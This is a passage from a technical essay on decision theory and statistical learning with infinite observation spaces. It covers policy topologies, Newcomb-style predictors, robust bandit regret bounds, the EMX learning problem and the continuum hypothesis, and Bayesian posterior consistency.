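for every test function f that is measurable in x, bounded and continuous in a, and suitably integrable. With two actions, f amounts to one function of x for each action, and the digit policies converge to the fair coin. Because f need not be continuous in x, a Borel isomorphism that recodes the readings leaves this topology unchanged, as long as μ is recoded with them. The jumps in the binary coding of [0,1] therefore do no harm here.

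If the action space is compact, the kernels form a compact metrizable space, once we identify those that differ only on a set of μ-probability zero. This can fail when the action space is not compact. For example, the constant policies that set 1, 2, 3, … volts have no convergent subsequence, just like the point masses on the counts. In a similar topology due to Borkar, which uses only test functions that vanish at infinity, this sequence converges to a "kernel" with total mass zero. Saldi and Yüksel show that the two topologies agree when the limit is a kernel and the action space is locally compact. A tightness condition on the actions prevents mass from escaping to infinity.

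The main drawback is that convergence depends on μ. The binary expansion of 1/3 is 0.010101…, so the digit policies alternate between red and green at that reading. They converge to a fair coin when x is uniform, but they do not converge when nature can put all the probability on 1/3. Saldi and Yüksel prove that convergence under μ carries over to any distribution of readings that has a suitably integrable density with respect to μ. This covers many credal sets, but not total ignorance about a brightness, which allows every point mass, because no μ gives positive probability to every reading.

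Over several steps, the distribution of later readings also depends on earlier actions. In *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018) therefore fix only the distribution of the initial state and compare the distributions over complete histories that policies produce. They show that these distributions form a compact set in the weak topology if each set of available actions is compact and the transition probabilities satisfy one of two groups of continuity conditions.

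One set of conditions requires the probability of each event at the next step to vary continuously with the action, but only measurably with the state. Under these conditions, the weak topology on the compact set coincides with a topology that Schäl introduced in 1975, whose test functions need to be continuous only in the actions. Feinberg and colleagues credit this result to Nowak, and its extension to action sets that depend on the history to Balder. This approach treats two policies as the same if they differ only on a set of histories that has probability zero.

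Even when the policy space needs randomised policies to be compact, an agent may still be able to act deterministically. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) treats problems in which no single state has positive probability. For any policy in such a problem and any finite list of rewards or costs, some deterministic policy has the same expected totals. The agent can use its continuous observation as the source of randomness instead of a coin. The deterministic policy depends on the list, and no single one matches a fair coin toss for all rewards at once.

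Limits need more care when two agents observe the same reading. Suppose both use the digit policy πₙ and receive 1 if their bets match, which they always do. As n grows, each policy converges to a fair coin, but two independent coins match only half the time. In the limit of the joint distributions, both agents follow the same coin, which they cannot do without shared randomness. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) first gives each agent access to all earlier actions. The second agent can then copy the first, so the limit is again a valid pair of policies.

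### Restricted classes of policies

The agent can also consider fewer policies. The continuous functions belong to Baire class 0. Pointwise limits of sequences of continuous functions belong to class 1, pointwise limits of sequences from class 1 belong to class 2, and so on through the countable ordinals. Aumann shows that a set of Borel functions from [0,1] to [0,1] has a σ-algebra that makes evaluation measurable exactly when a single Baire class contains the whole set. For the continuous functions, we can use the Borel σ-algebra generated by the uniform distance.

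With two actions, every continuous deterministic policy on [0,1] is constant. A more useful class is the randomised policies whose probability p(x) of betting green has slope at most L. Like the curves of limited steepness earlier, these policies form a compact space under the uniform distance. This requires no reference measure. Another option is to use policies with one or more parameters, such as "bet green when x is at least θ".

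However, the best policy may lie outside the class. Suppose the correct bet is green for x ≥ 1/2 and red otherwise, and a correct bet earns a reward of 1. If x is uniform, the best policy with slope at most L ≥ 1 earns 1/(4L) less on average than always betting correctly, which is 0.0025 for L = 100. But if nature can choose x, it can limit the agent's expected reward to about 1/2 by picking readings near 1/2, however large L is. If the correct bet instead depends on the n-th binary digit of x, an accurate policy needs a slope that grows roughly like 2ⁿ.

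For some problems, researchers can show that restricting the class of policies loses little or no performance. *Near Optimality of Lipschitz and Smooth Policies in Controlled Diffusions* (2024) concerns policies with bounded slope in systems driven by continuous random noise. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) notes that one can restrict the search to linear policies in certain problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. Each such result depends on the structure of the environment.

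### Quasi-Borel spaces

Heunen and colleagues keep all Borel policies and change the notion of a measurable space. A quasi-Borel space is a set X with a collection of functions from the real line to X, which serve as its random variables. The collection must contain all constant functions. It must also be closed under composition with a measurable function from the real line to itself, and under combining countably many of its members on disjoint Borel pieces of the line.

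This construction builds random seeds into the definition of the space. A random policy assigns a policy to each real-valued seed ω, and it is admissible exactly when the resulting action is a measurable function of ω and x together. Evaluation then respects the structure automatically. This does not conflict with Aumann's theorem, because the measurable sets of pairs (π, x) now include more than those generated by rectangles.

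Heunen and colleagues use this to define a prior over functions in linear regression. A program draws a slope and an intercept from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and returns the line as a function. They also prove that the space of kernels is a quotient of the space of random functions, formed by treating random functions with the same kernel as equal. The two agents above, for example, have different seed rules but the same kernel.

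*Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) notes that probability in quasi-Borel spaces differs from the usual theory only on spaces that are not standard Borel. The space of all Borel policies on [0,1] is not standard Borel, so results that rely on that structure, such as the existence of conditional distributions, do not automatically hold for beliefs about policies. Heunen and colleagues had to prove a new version of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeable sequences for quasi-Borel spaces. *Quasi-Measurable Spaces* (2021) generalises quasi-Borel spaces by allowing sources of randomness other than the real line and dropping the requirement that functions on disjoint pieces can be combined.

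### Environments that respond to the policy

An ordinary environment responds only to the agent's actions. But in Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one. The distribution of observations then depends on the agent's policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

In an ordinary environment, the topology on policies is only a tool for proofs, because expected rewards alone determine which policies are best. When the environment depends on the policy, the topology also determines which predictors satisfy the infra-Bayesian continuity condition. With finitely many observations, the condition allows a repeated Newcomb problem in which the predictor fills the box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box for the next 100 rounds. The condition excludes a predictor that requires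 the agent to do so forever, because a single change to the policy in the distant future would then affect whether the box is filled today.

When readings lie in [0,1], different topologies allow different predictors. Besides pointwise convergence and the Young topology, we can use what Saldi and Yüksel call a strong topology, in which policies are close if their action distributions are close for most readings. The table shows which quantities vary continuously with a randomised policy when μ is uniform.

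| What the predictor measures | Pointwise limits of sequences | Young topology | Strong topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability of green at x = 0.5 | continuous | undefined | undefined |
| The average probability of green | continuous | continuous | continuous |
| How often two independent runs on the same reading agree | continuous | discontinuous | continuous |
| Does every sequence of measurable policies have a convergent subsequence? | no | yes | no |

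The discontinuity arises because two runs of the digit policy πₙ on the same reading always agree, while two runs of the coin policy agree half the time. In the strong topology, the digit policies don't converge to the coin policy, so the probability that two runs agree can be continuous, but the space of policies is not compact. Saldi and Yüksel recommend the weak topology for policies and the strong topology for models of the environment. A predictor that runs the policy makes it part of the environment, so both recommendations apply to it, and neither topology gives both compactness and continuity.

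This can leave the agent without a best policy. Suppose it receives the probability that two independent runs on the same reading agree, minus the fine

Σₖ 2⁻ᵏ dₖ, for k = 0, 1, 2, ….

The number dₖ is the largest difference between 1/2 and the agent's average probability of green in any of the 2ᵏ equal intervals that divide [0,1]. The policy πₙ is fined nothing for k < n and a total of 2⁻ⁿ for the remaining k, so it earns 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. No policy can earn 1, because it would have to be deterministic at almost every reading and also bet green on exactly half of every interval in these divisions, which is impossible. In an ordinary one-step problem with two actions, the agent could choose the better action at each reading.

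Noise in the predictor's sensor removes the problem. Suppose the second run uses a separate measurement of x, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.001. The agreement rate for π₁₀ is then just over 50 per cent, and tends to 50 per cent as n grows. More generally, if the two readings have a joint density, the agreement rate is continuous in the Young topology. The agent's payoff is then a continuous function on a compact space, so a best policy exists. A best policy also exists if the sensor reports only a fixed number of digits.

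Infra-Bayesian theory has a further difficulty with predictors. It represents a predictor by a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy that might be predicted. An agent that ever departs from the predicted policy receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana. Nature selects the environment to keep the reward low, so it has to choose the one with the correct prediction. This works only if an incorrect prediction has some chance of being exposed.

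In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see whether the box is full. A perfect predictor that wrongly expects it to take both boxes leaves the box empty, so the agent never gets to show what it would do with a full one. Giving the predictor a small chance of error solves this, as does treating some events as possible but infinitesimally unlikely.

With continuous readings, the same problem arises whenever a predictor's response depends on what the agent does at a single reading of probability zero. A small chance of error cannot give positive probability to each of uncountably many readings. The problem disappears if the response depends only on the agent's Young measure and the readings have distribution μ. Two deterministic policies with different Young measures act differently on a set of readings with positive probability, so the agent has a positive probability of exposing any error that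 affects the predictor's response.

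## Do regret bounds survive an infinite observation space?

Many regret bounds, including some of the oldest, hold for infinitely many possible observations. Kosoy states one for an agent that chooses among k arms for N rounds, where each arm has a fixed, unknown distribution of rewards on [−1,1]. A standard algorithm has expected regret of at most 8√(kN ln N) + 3k. For ten arms and a million rounds, this is about 94,000, or less than 0.1 per round. The bound is the same whether the rewards take two values or a continuum, because the agent only has to estimate each arm's mean.

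Kosoy adds that most such results also hold for unbounded rewards that are subgaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution. Some condition on the tails is necessary. Suppose an agent chooses between two arms for N rounds. The first arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The second either always gives 0, or gives N² with probability 1/N² and 0 otherwise. In the latter case the second arm's mean reward is 1, but even an agent that plays it every round sees a nonzero reward with probability at most 1/N. The agent almost certainly can't tell the two cases apart, so in one of them its regret is at least about N/4.

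An agent needs more than a few means if its hypotheses concern the whole distribution of a complicated observation.

### Maximin regret

In Appel and Kosoy's framework, the agent chooses an action a on each of T rounds, sees an observation o and receives a known reward r(a, o) in [0,1]. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action. M is true if o is always drawn from a distribution in M(a). That distribution may change from round to round and may depend on the whole history.

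Let f^M(a) be the worst-case expected reward of action a under M. The regret relative to a true hypothesis M is

T · max_a f^M(a) − (expected total reward).

Suppose M describes the earlier lamp, where nature chooses the probability of green, between 0.3 and 0.6, after seeing the bet. Betting red gives the best guarantee, 0.4 per round, so the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 400. If the lamp shows green 55 per cent of the time, an agent that always bets green earns about 550, so its regret is negative.

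Several hypotheses can be true at once. The hypothesis "between 0.5 and 0.6" is also true of this lamp, and it guarantees 0.5 for a bet on green. An agent with low regret relative to every hypothesis in its class must therefore earn nearly 0.5 per round. Researchers in adversarial learning usually compare the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight instead. Appel and Kosoy avoid that benchmark because, for some robust decision processes, regret against it grows exponentially with episode length.

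### Deciding and estimating

Appel and Kosoy divide the agent's task into two parts. An estimator uses the history to predict a distribution M̂(a) of observations for each action a. A decision rule uses this prediction to choose an action. A good rule either earns close to the best guaranteed reward or is likely to produce an observation that exposes an error in the prediction.

They measure errors with the Hellinger distance, whose square is

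D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σₒ √(μ(o)ν(o)).

An integral over densities replaces the sum for continuous distributions. The distance is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they do not overlap. The distance from a prediction to a credal set is the distance to the nearest distribution in the set. For example, the prediction "green with probability 0.5" is at distance 0 from the hypothesis "green with probability between 0.3 and 0.6".

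The decision-estimation coefficient describes how difficult the decisions are. In the version that Appel and Kosoy introduce, the agent draws its action a from a distribution p, and an opponent draws a hypothesis M from a distribution q whose total mass may be less than 1. The coefficient at accuracy ε is

min over p, max over q, of E[max f^M − f^M̂(a)],

where the opponent must keep the expected value of D²(M̂(a), M(a)) at or below ε². In words, it is the most the agent can lose to hypotheses that its next observation would hardly distinguish from its prediction. A hypothesis at squared distance 2ε² still counts, but with weight at most 1/2.

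Let β bound the estimator's total squared error over T rounds, and let α bound the total amount by which it overestimates the reward. If each bound fails with probability at most δ, then

regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

The estimator needs both bounds because a prediction with zero error can still overestimate the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis puts an arm's reward at 0.7 or more, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so its error is 0, but it is 0.1 too high every round.

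If the coefficient is proportional to ε, β grows like log T and α like √T, then regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. If the coefficient instead shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^q for any q < 1. Neither result assumes finitely many observations, although some minima and maxima may have to become infima and suprema. An infinite observation space therefore creates difficulties mainly for the estimator.

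### Where the proof uses finitely many observations

Appel and Kosoy's general-purpose estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor, and after each observation o the estimator multiplies this bettor's wealth by

√(μ(o)/M̂(o)) + D²(M̂, μ),

where μ is the distribution in the hypothesis's credal set that is closest to the prediction M̂. One more bettor bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. The estimator chooses M̂ so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true hypothesis tends to gain when the prediction is wrong, but it can never own more than everything. For a class of |H| hypotheses, this gives

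β ≤ ln(2|H|/δ).

With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the total squared error is at most 12.2, whether there are two possible observations or a trillion. The proof relies on the number of possible observations being finite, but the bound does not depend on that number.

The betting formula divides by M̂(o), so the proof needs M̂(o) to be positive. To ensure this, Appel and Kosoy add a bettor that always predicts the uniform distribution. If M̂ gave some observation probability zero, moving a small probability η to that observation would cost the other bettors an amount proportional to η, but it would bring M̂ closer to the uniform distribution by an amount proportional to √η. For small η the gain is larger, so the original M̂ was not the best choice.

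On an infinite observation space, a reference measure could replace the uniform distribution. For counts, we can give n the weight 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, which is positive for every n. For voltages, we can use a normal distribution, provided that every distribution in the hypotheses has a density with respect to it. The bets then compare densities, and the argument about η applies to any set of readings with positive reference probability.

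This would not complete the proof. Appel and Kosoy also use calculus on the set of predictions with full support, which is open when there are finitely many observations. With infinitely many, an arbitrarily small change in total variation can make a positive probability or density zero somewhere, so the set is not open. They also need a best prediction to exist, which they prove using the compactness of the set of distributions over a finite set.

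Some hypotheses have no reference measure. For example, the credal set of all distributions on [0,1] with mean 1/2 contains uncountably many distributions that do not overlap. Restricting nature can exclude such cases. Kosoy and Pathak discuss smoothed adversaries, which may only choose distributions with density at most 1/σ relative to a fixed base measure. If the base measure is uniform on [0,1] and σ = 0.01, nature has to spread its probability over a set of length at least 0.01. They report that this restriction makes online learning as easy as learning from independent samples. But the learner knows the restriction in advance, whereas in robust bandits it has to learn the credal set.

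### Point masses and covering numbers

If there are infinitely many hypotheses, the bound ln(2|H|/δ) is infinite. Appel and Kosoy then use the covering number N(ε), the smallest number of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is within Hellinger distance ε of one of them for all actions. They enlarge each of these hypotheses to include all distributions within ε of it. A true hypothesis then lies inside an enlarged one, and the estimator can work with the finite list. When the observation space is finite, this gives

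β ≤ 2 ln(2N(ε)/δ) + 8Tε² for every ε > 0.

Suppose a sensor always shows the same number x in [0,1], whatever the agent does. The hypothesis for x assigns every action the point mass at x. These hypotheses form a compact set in the weak topology, because the point mass varies continuously with x. But any two of them are at Hellinger distance 1, so N(ε) is infinite for every ε < 1. For ε ≥ 1 the formula gives at least 8T, which is useless because the total squared error cannot exceed T.

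Yet the problem is trivial. After one observation the agent knows x and can take the best action from then on, so its total regret is at most 1.

The general regret theorem still works with a different estimator, one that predicts the uniform distribution on the first round and the observed number afterwards. This gives β = 1 and α ≤ 1. For both kinds of prediction, every hypothesis is at distance 0 or 1, and a hypothesis at distance 0 causes no loss if the agent takes its best action. The opponent can give the hypotheses at distance 1 a total weight of at most ε², so the coefficient for these predictions is at most ε² = 1/T. The regret is therefore at most 2 + 1 = 3, which shows that the covering-number bound fails because it is too crude for this class.

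The same thing happens on a smaller scale with finitely many observations. If the sensor has a million possible readings and δ = 0.01, the covering bound for the squared error is about 38. The bound grows without limit as the number of readings increases, even though the agent still makes only one mistake.

Adding noise makes the covering number finite but makes learning harder. Suppose the sensor reports x plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. The squared Hellinger distance between the hypotheses for x and y is 1 − exp(−(x − y)²/0.08), so 18 hypotheses cover the class at ε = 0.1.

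Larger credal sets can also make the covering number finite. Suppose that for each m between 0.1 and 0.9, there is a hypothesis that allows every distribution on [0,1] with mean m. Moving a small share of a distribution's probability to the point 1 raises its mean slightly and changes the distribution little in Hellinger distance. At ε = 0.1, 202 hypotheses are enough for a cover, even though no reference measure exists.

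| Hypotheses | Covering number at ε = 0.1 | Observations needed to find the parameter to within a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is exactly x | infinite | 1 |
| The reading is x plus normal noise | 18 | 100 |
| The reading has mean m | at most 202 | at most 2,500 |

In this table, the class with the infinite covering number is the easiest to learn.

When only means matter, the agent can also reduce the problem to one with finitely many observations. Suppose the reward is linear in a reading o from [0,1] and the hypotheses constrain only the mean of o. The agent can record 1 with probability o and 0 otherwise. The recorded value has the same mean as the reading, so both the hypotheses and the expected rewards carry over to a problem with two possible observations. For d readings, the agent randomizes each one separately and has 2^d possible records.

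Rounding also works if the reward changes gradually with the reading. In the point-mass example, suppose the reward's slope is at most L. The agent can divide [0,1] into T equal cells, record only the cell containing the reading, and count the lowest reward in that cell. This understates the reward by at most L/T per round, or L in total. There are now T hypotheses, and the estimator's squared error is at most ln(2T/δ). In general, rounding may discard information the agent needs to tell hypotheses apart, which can increase the decision-estimation coefficient.

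### Robust linear bandits and decision processes

Appel and Kosoy apply their theory to robust linear bandits with finitely many actions and observations. A hypothesis is a point z in a space of dimension Z. For each action it allows the distributions that satisfy W linear equations, whose coefficients depend linearly on z. They prove a regret bound of order

Z(1/s + 1)R√(WT),

up to logarithmic factors. Here s measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the edges of the set of all distributions, and R is similar to the condition number of a matrix. Kosoy's earlier bound had Z² in place of Z.

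The numbers of actions and observations do not appear in the regret bound. The logarithm of the covering number grows only like 2Z ln(1/ε), so the number of parameters in a hypothesis determines how much the agent has to learn. But this alone does not give a bound for a continuous sensor, because s may tend to 0 or R may grow without limit as we divide the sensor's range more finely.

Kosoy and Pathak work directly with a continuum of outcomes. Their hypotheses are linear equations for each arm's mean outcome. Their simplest algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of combinations of arm and mean outcome that it currently treats as possible.

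1. **Choose.** If the ellipsoid contains no possible mean for some arm, choose that arm. Otherwise choose the arm with the greatest worst-case reward over the means in the ellipsoid.
2. **Average.** Play the arm n times and average the outcomes. The average is within about 1/√n of the average of the true means.
3. **Update.** If the arm and this average lie outside the ellipsoid, enlarge it to include them.

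The ellipsoid grows by at least a constant factor with each update, so there are about log n updates. Rounds that lead to an update add about n to the regret in total, and the remaining rounds add about 1/√n each. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is therefore at most n + T/√n, and setting n = T^(2/3) makes this T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and the regret is of order 10,000. Kosoy and Pathak's full algorithm reduces the regret to order √T, or 1,000 in this example, and they show that no algorithm can do better than order √T. The analysis needs no Hellinger distance or reference measure because the agent estimates means rather than distributions.

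Appel and Kosoy's other application is to robust decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each. Rewards range over [0,1] and the credal set for the next state and reward can be any closed convex set of distributions, so the class of hypotheses is infinite-dimensional.

They replace each hypothesis with a simpler one that is still true. For each step and state, the simpler hypothesis names one recommended action and says only that

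E[f(next state) + reward] ≥ c

after that action. This condition describes a half-space of distributions. It says nothing about the other actions. For example, f can be the total reward that the agent can guarantee from the next state onwards, and c the total it can guarantee from the current state. If the original hypothesis is true, so is this inequality. An agent that follows the recommendations is also guaranteed at least as much as before, so low regret relative to the simpler hypothesis implies low regret relative to the original.

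For each step and state, the simpler hypothesis has S + 1 numbers and one recommended action. With 5 states and 10 steps, that is 300 numbers and 50 actions, however precisely the agent measures rewards. Appel and Kosoy build a special estimator for these half-spaces, whose squared error grows like HS² log T. The resulting regret is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. This bound requires that nature has some way to keep the expected remaining reward in an episode at or below 1, whatever the agent does.

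The previous bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), but one factor of H comes from not limiting the total reward to 1. If we remove that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is better once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 156,250 episodes for 5 states and 2 actions. The new algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T.

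### Rich observations with few hidden states

The regret bound for decision processes grows with the number of states. If the agent sees camera images and treats each one as a separate state, the bound is infinite. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each hypothesis gives one distribution, has two ways to handle this.

One way to keep a regret bound when there are infinitely many observations is to limit the number of policies. Suppose the agent sees an image, bets on green or red, and receives a reward in [0,1]. It first bets at random for n rounds. To estimate a policy's expected reward, it averages over all n rounds, counting twice the reward when its bet matched the policy's and 0 otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality, n = (2/ε²) ln(2K/δ) rounds are enough to estimate the expected rewards of all K policies to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however many images are possible.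 For a million policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 3,800 rounds.

Limiting the policies is not enough when an episode has many steps. For example, an agent might make 20 binary choices per episode, with only one of the 2²⁰ sequences earning a reward. If the images reveal nothing, the agent needs about half a million episodes on average to find that sequence. If each image shows whether the choices so far are correct, the agent learns at least one correct choice from every failed episode, so it succeeds within 21 episodes.

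The second case has only two hidden states at each step, "correct so far" and "already wrong", however many images there are. An agent that can't yet interpret the images also has to learn a decoder, a function from images to hidden states. Since 2016, researchers have proved bounds for such problems that depend on the numbers of hidden states, actions and steps and on the logarithm of the number of candidate decoders, but not on the number of images.

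Such regret bounds assume that one of the candidate hypotheses is correct. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe reinforcement learning without a correct hypothesis as usually statistically intractable, and say that good bounds exist only for very simple problems. Robust hypotheses weaken the assumption, because they can describe the environment partially and only what they do say about it has to be true.

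The other approach assumes that rewards vary smoothly with the image. Let an image be a point of [0,1]^d, and let the expected reward of each bet have slope at most 1. If we divide the cube into cells of side w, the better bet can differ from cell to cell, with an advantage of about w. The agent needs about 1/w² observations in each cell to find the better bet, and there are w⁻ᵈ cells. Over T rounds, the regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)). For one pixel this is T^(2/3). For ten pixels it is T^(11/12), so halving the average regret takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as many rounds.

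If each of the ten pixels has only ten brightness levels, the observation space is finite but contains ten billion images. An agent that knows only that rewards are smooth faces almost the same problem there as in the continuous space, so the continuum isn't the source of the difficulty.

### A learning problem that set theory does not decide

In 2019, mathematicians described a learning problem with observations in [0,1] that can be proved neither solvable nor unsolvable from the usual axioms of set theory. The agent receives independent samples from an unknown distribution that gives probability 1 to some finite set. With probability at least 2/3, it must name a finite set to which the distribution gives probability at least 2/3. The number of samples must be fixed in advance and be the same for all such distributions. The problem is a case of "estimating the maximum", or EMX.

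When the observations are counts, three samples are enough. The agent names every count up to the largest it has seen, and the probability that this set falls short is at most (2/3)³, or about 0.30.

The usual order on [0,1] does not help because infinitely many numbers lie below any positive one. Under the continuum hypothesis, however, we can use the order from the earlier example about averaging over policies, in which each number has only countably many predecessors. For each x, we list its predecessors as first, second, third and so on. Given three numbers, let x be the last in this order, and let y be whichever of the other two comes later in x's list. The pair x and y then determines a finite set that contains all three numbers, consisting of x, y and everything before y in x's list.

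By repeating this step, the agent can find two of its samples that determine a finite set containing all of them. Suppose it has 17 samples. If the set that a given pair determines has probability below 2/3, the chance that it contains the other 15 samples is less than (2/3)¹⁵. There are 136 pairs, so the agent chooses such a set with probability less than 0.32.

More generally, the problem is solvable exactly when there are only finitely many infinite cardinalities between that of the natural numbers and that of the real line. The usual axioms of set theory don't settle whether this is true. The proof allows any function from samples to finite sets as a learner. It covers only distributions on finite sets, so every subset of [0,1] has a probability.

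Hart (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, shows that no Borel measurable function can solve the problem, and he thinks the original paper should have been titled "EMX-learning is impossible". For some m, a solution would give a rule that removes one number from every set of m + 1 numbers so that each remaining set of m numbers comes from only finitely many original sets. If the learner is Borel, so is the rule. A Borel function is continuous on some countable intersection of dense open sets. Near any point of that intersection, the rule therefore always removes the number in the same position, say the largest. Hart then fixes the other m numbers so that the largest can take uncountably many values within the intersection. The rule leaves the same m numbers for all of these sets, which contradicts the requirement that they come from only finitely many.

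Allowing universally measurable learners helped with best responses but does not help here. For at least one position, the sets from which the rule removes the number in that position together have positive volume. By Fubini's theorem, we can then fix the other m numbers so that the rule leaves the same set for uncountably many values of the removed number.

The policies in the regret bounds above are measurable, so their guarantees do not depend on the continuum hypothesis. But the answer to the EMX problem, in which the agent must name a finite set of readings, does depend on the observation space. If the readings come from a finite list, the agent can name all of them without any samples. If they are counts, it needs three samples, and if they are brightnesses in [0,1], no measurable rule works. These differences depend on the finite-set requirement, because an agent allowed to name an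 interval could name [0,1] and always be right.

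## Does a Bayesian agent still find the truth, and can it compute its beliefs?

The regret bounds concern an agent's reward. We can also ask whether a Bayesian agent's beliefs approach the truth, whether they depend too much on details of the model, and whether a program can compute them. The beliefs can fail to converge to the truth even when the observations are counts. They become extremely sensitive to the model when each observation is very improbable. They can be uncomputable when the agent conditions on an exact real number.

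### Doob's theorem

Suppose each value of a parameter θ stands for a hypothesis P_θ about the distribution of one observation. The agent starts with a prior distribution over θ. After n independent observations, its posterior is the conditional distribution of θ given those observations. Doob showed in 1949 that the posterior almost always converges to the truth, but he only outlined the proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) supplies the details.

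The theorem assumes that the parameter θ and the observations take values in standard Borel spaces, with a chosen topology on the parameter space. It also assumes that P_θ(A) is a measurable function of θ for every event A, and that different parameters give different distributions. Under these assumptions, the posterior is consistent at every θ in some set of prior probability 1. This means that if such a θ is the true parameter, then with probability 1 the posterior probability of each neighbourhood of θ tends to 1.

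1. Take a countable family of events that determines every distribution. By the strong law of large numbers, the long-run frequencies of these events reveal P_θ, and therefore θ.
2. This gives a function from infinite sequences of observations to parameters. By the Luzin–Souslin theorem, which we used earlier to splice two embeddings, the function is measurable. Miller calls this step surprisingly nontrivial, and it is where the proof needs standard Borel spaces.
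3. As n grows, the agent's probability for any statement about θ converges to its probability given the whole infinite sequence. The whole sequence reveals θ, so the limit is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.
4. Each statement may have its own exceptional set of parameters. Countably many open sets are enough to describe all neighbourhoods, so the exceptional sets together still have prior probability zero.

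The proof doesn't require compactness or continuous dependence on θ. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on control with an unknown environment, states the theorem for arbitrary Polish spaces.

An agent's observations usually depend on its actions, so they are not independent. Step 3 still works because it is a case of Lévy's upward theorem, which holds for any process. The agent's probability for an event converges to the truth if the complete history determines whether the event happens. But the history may never determine what an untried action would have done, so the agent's beliefs about that may not converge to the truth.

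The guarantee holds only for parameters in a set of prior probability 1. If the prior puts all its mass on a single θ, the theorem still holds, but the agent is wrong whenever another parameter is true. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior makes the exceptional set small. When θ consists of finitely many real numbers and the prior has a positive density everywhere, the exceptional set has volume zero. But the theorem does not identify which parameters are in that set, so we cannot use it to check whether the posterior is consistent at a particular θ. The theorem is also less useful when a hypothesis has infinitely many parameters, because the exceptional set can then be very large even for a prior that looks sensible.

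### Freedman's counterexamples and Schwartz's condition

If there are finitely many possible observations, the agent's posterior converges to the true distribution as long as that distribution lies in the support of the prior, meaning that the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. In 1963 David Freedman showed that this condition is not enough when the observations are counts. His result, as reported in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013), applies to any true distribution that gives positive probability to infinitely many counts, and to any false distribution. For each such pair, there is a prior that has the true distribution in its support but whose posterior converges to the false one with probability one.

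We can build such a prior for the agent that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and records the number of tosses. The true distribution P gives the count n probability 2⁻ⁿ. Let P_k be P conditioned on the count being at most k, and let Q be the distribution of the count for a coin that lands heads with probability 1/4. The prior gives Q probability 1/2 and divides the rest among P₁, P₂, …, with P_k's share proportional to e^(−4ᵏ). Since P_k converges to P as k grows, the prior's support contains P.

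After 1,000 observations, P typically fits the data better than Q by a factor of about e²⁸⁸, and so does any P_k that the data have not ruled out. But a single count above k rules out P_k, and the largest of 1,000 counts is usually at least 10. The remaining P_k then have a total prior probability below e^(−1,000,000), so the agent is almost certain of Q. More data make this worse, because the largest count grows roughly like log₂ n. The exponent 4ᵏ for the first surviving P_k therefore grows roughly like n², while the evidence against Q grows only like n.

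This does not contradict Doob's theorem, because the posterior is consistent if Q or any P_k is true, and these have total prior probability 1. The posterior is inconsistent if P is true, but P has prior probability 0.

To see why finitely many outcomes prevent the failure, we can measure how quickly the data count against a hypothesis. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q is

D(P, Q) = Σₙ P(n) ln(P(n)/Q(n)).

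If P is true, the likelihood of Q after n observations is about e^(−nD(P, Q)) times that of P. With finitely many outcomes, a hypothesis near P gives nearly the right probability to every outcome that can occur, so its divergence from P is near zero. When the observations are counts, P_k can be very close to P in the weak topology and still have D(P, P_k) = ∞, because P_k gives probability zero to counts above k. In the example, D(P, Q) is about 0.288, and no hypothesis in the prior has a smaller divergence from P.

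Lorraine Schwartz turned this into a sufficient condition in 1965. If, for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses Q with D(P, Q) < ε, then the posterior concentrates on every weak neighbourhood of P. For smaller neighbourhoods, she also requires statistical tests that distinguish P from all the hypotheses outside the neighbourhood, with error probabilities that tend to zero. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes Schwartz's result as an improvement on Doob's theorem because it applies to particular true distributions and leaves no unidentified exceptions.

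In the coin example, we can meet the condition by replacing each P_k, for k ≥ 2, with the mixture (1 − 1/k)P + (1/k)Q. Its divergence from P is at most −ln(1 − 1/k), which tends to zero. The posterior now converges to P even if we keep the tiny weights e^(−4ᵏ), because no count ever rules out a mixture, and a fixed weight, however small, only delays convergence.

The same condition shows that continuous observations do not by themselves prevent the agent from finding the truth. If a voltage is normally distributed with unknown mean m and standard deviation 0.1, the divergence between the hypotheses for m and m′ is 50(m − m′)², so any prior with the true mean in its support satisfies the condition.

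| Observations | Hypotheses the prior may cover | Is it enough that the truth is in the support? |
|---|---|---|
| Six colours | all distributions | yes |
| Counts | coin tosses until heads, unknown probability of heads between 0 and 1 | yes |
| Counts | all distributions | no |
| Voltages | normal, unknown mean, standard deviation 0.1 | yes |
| Voltages | all distributions | no |

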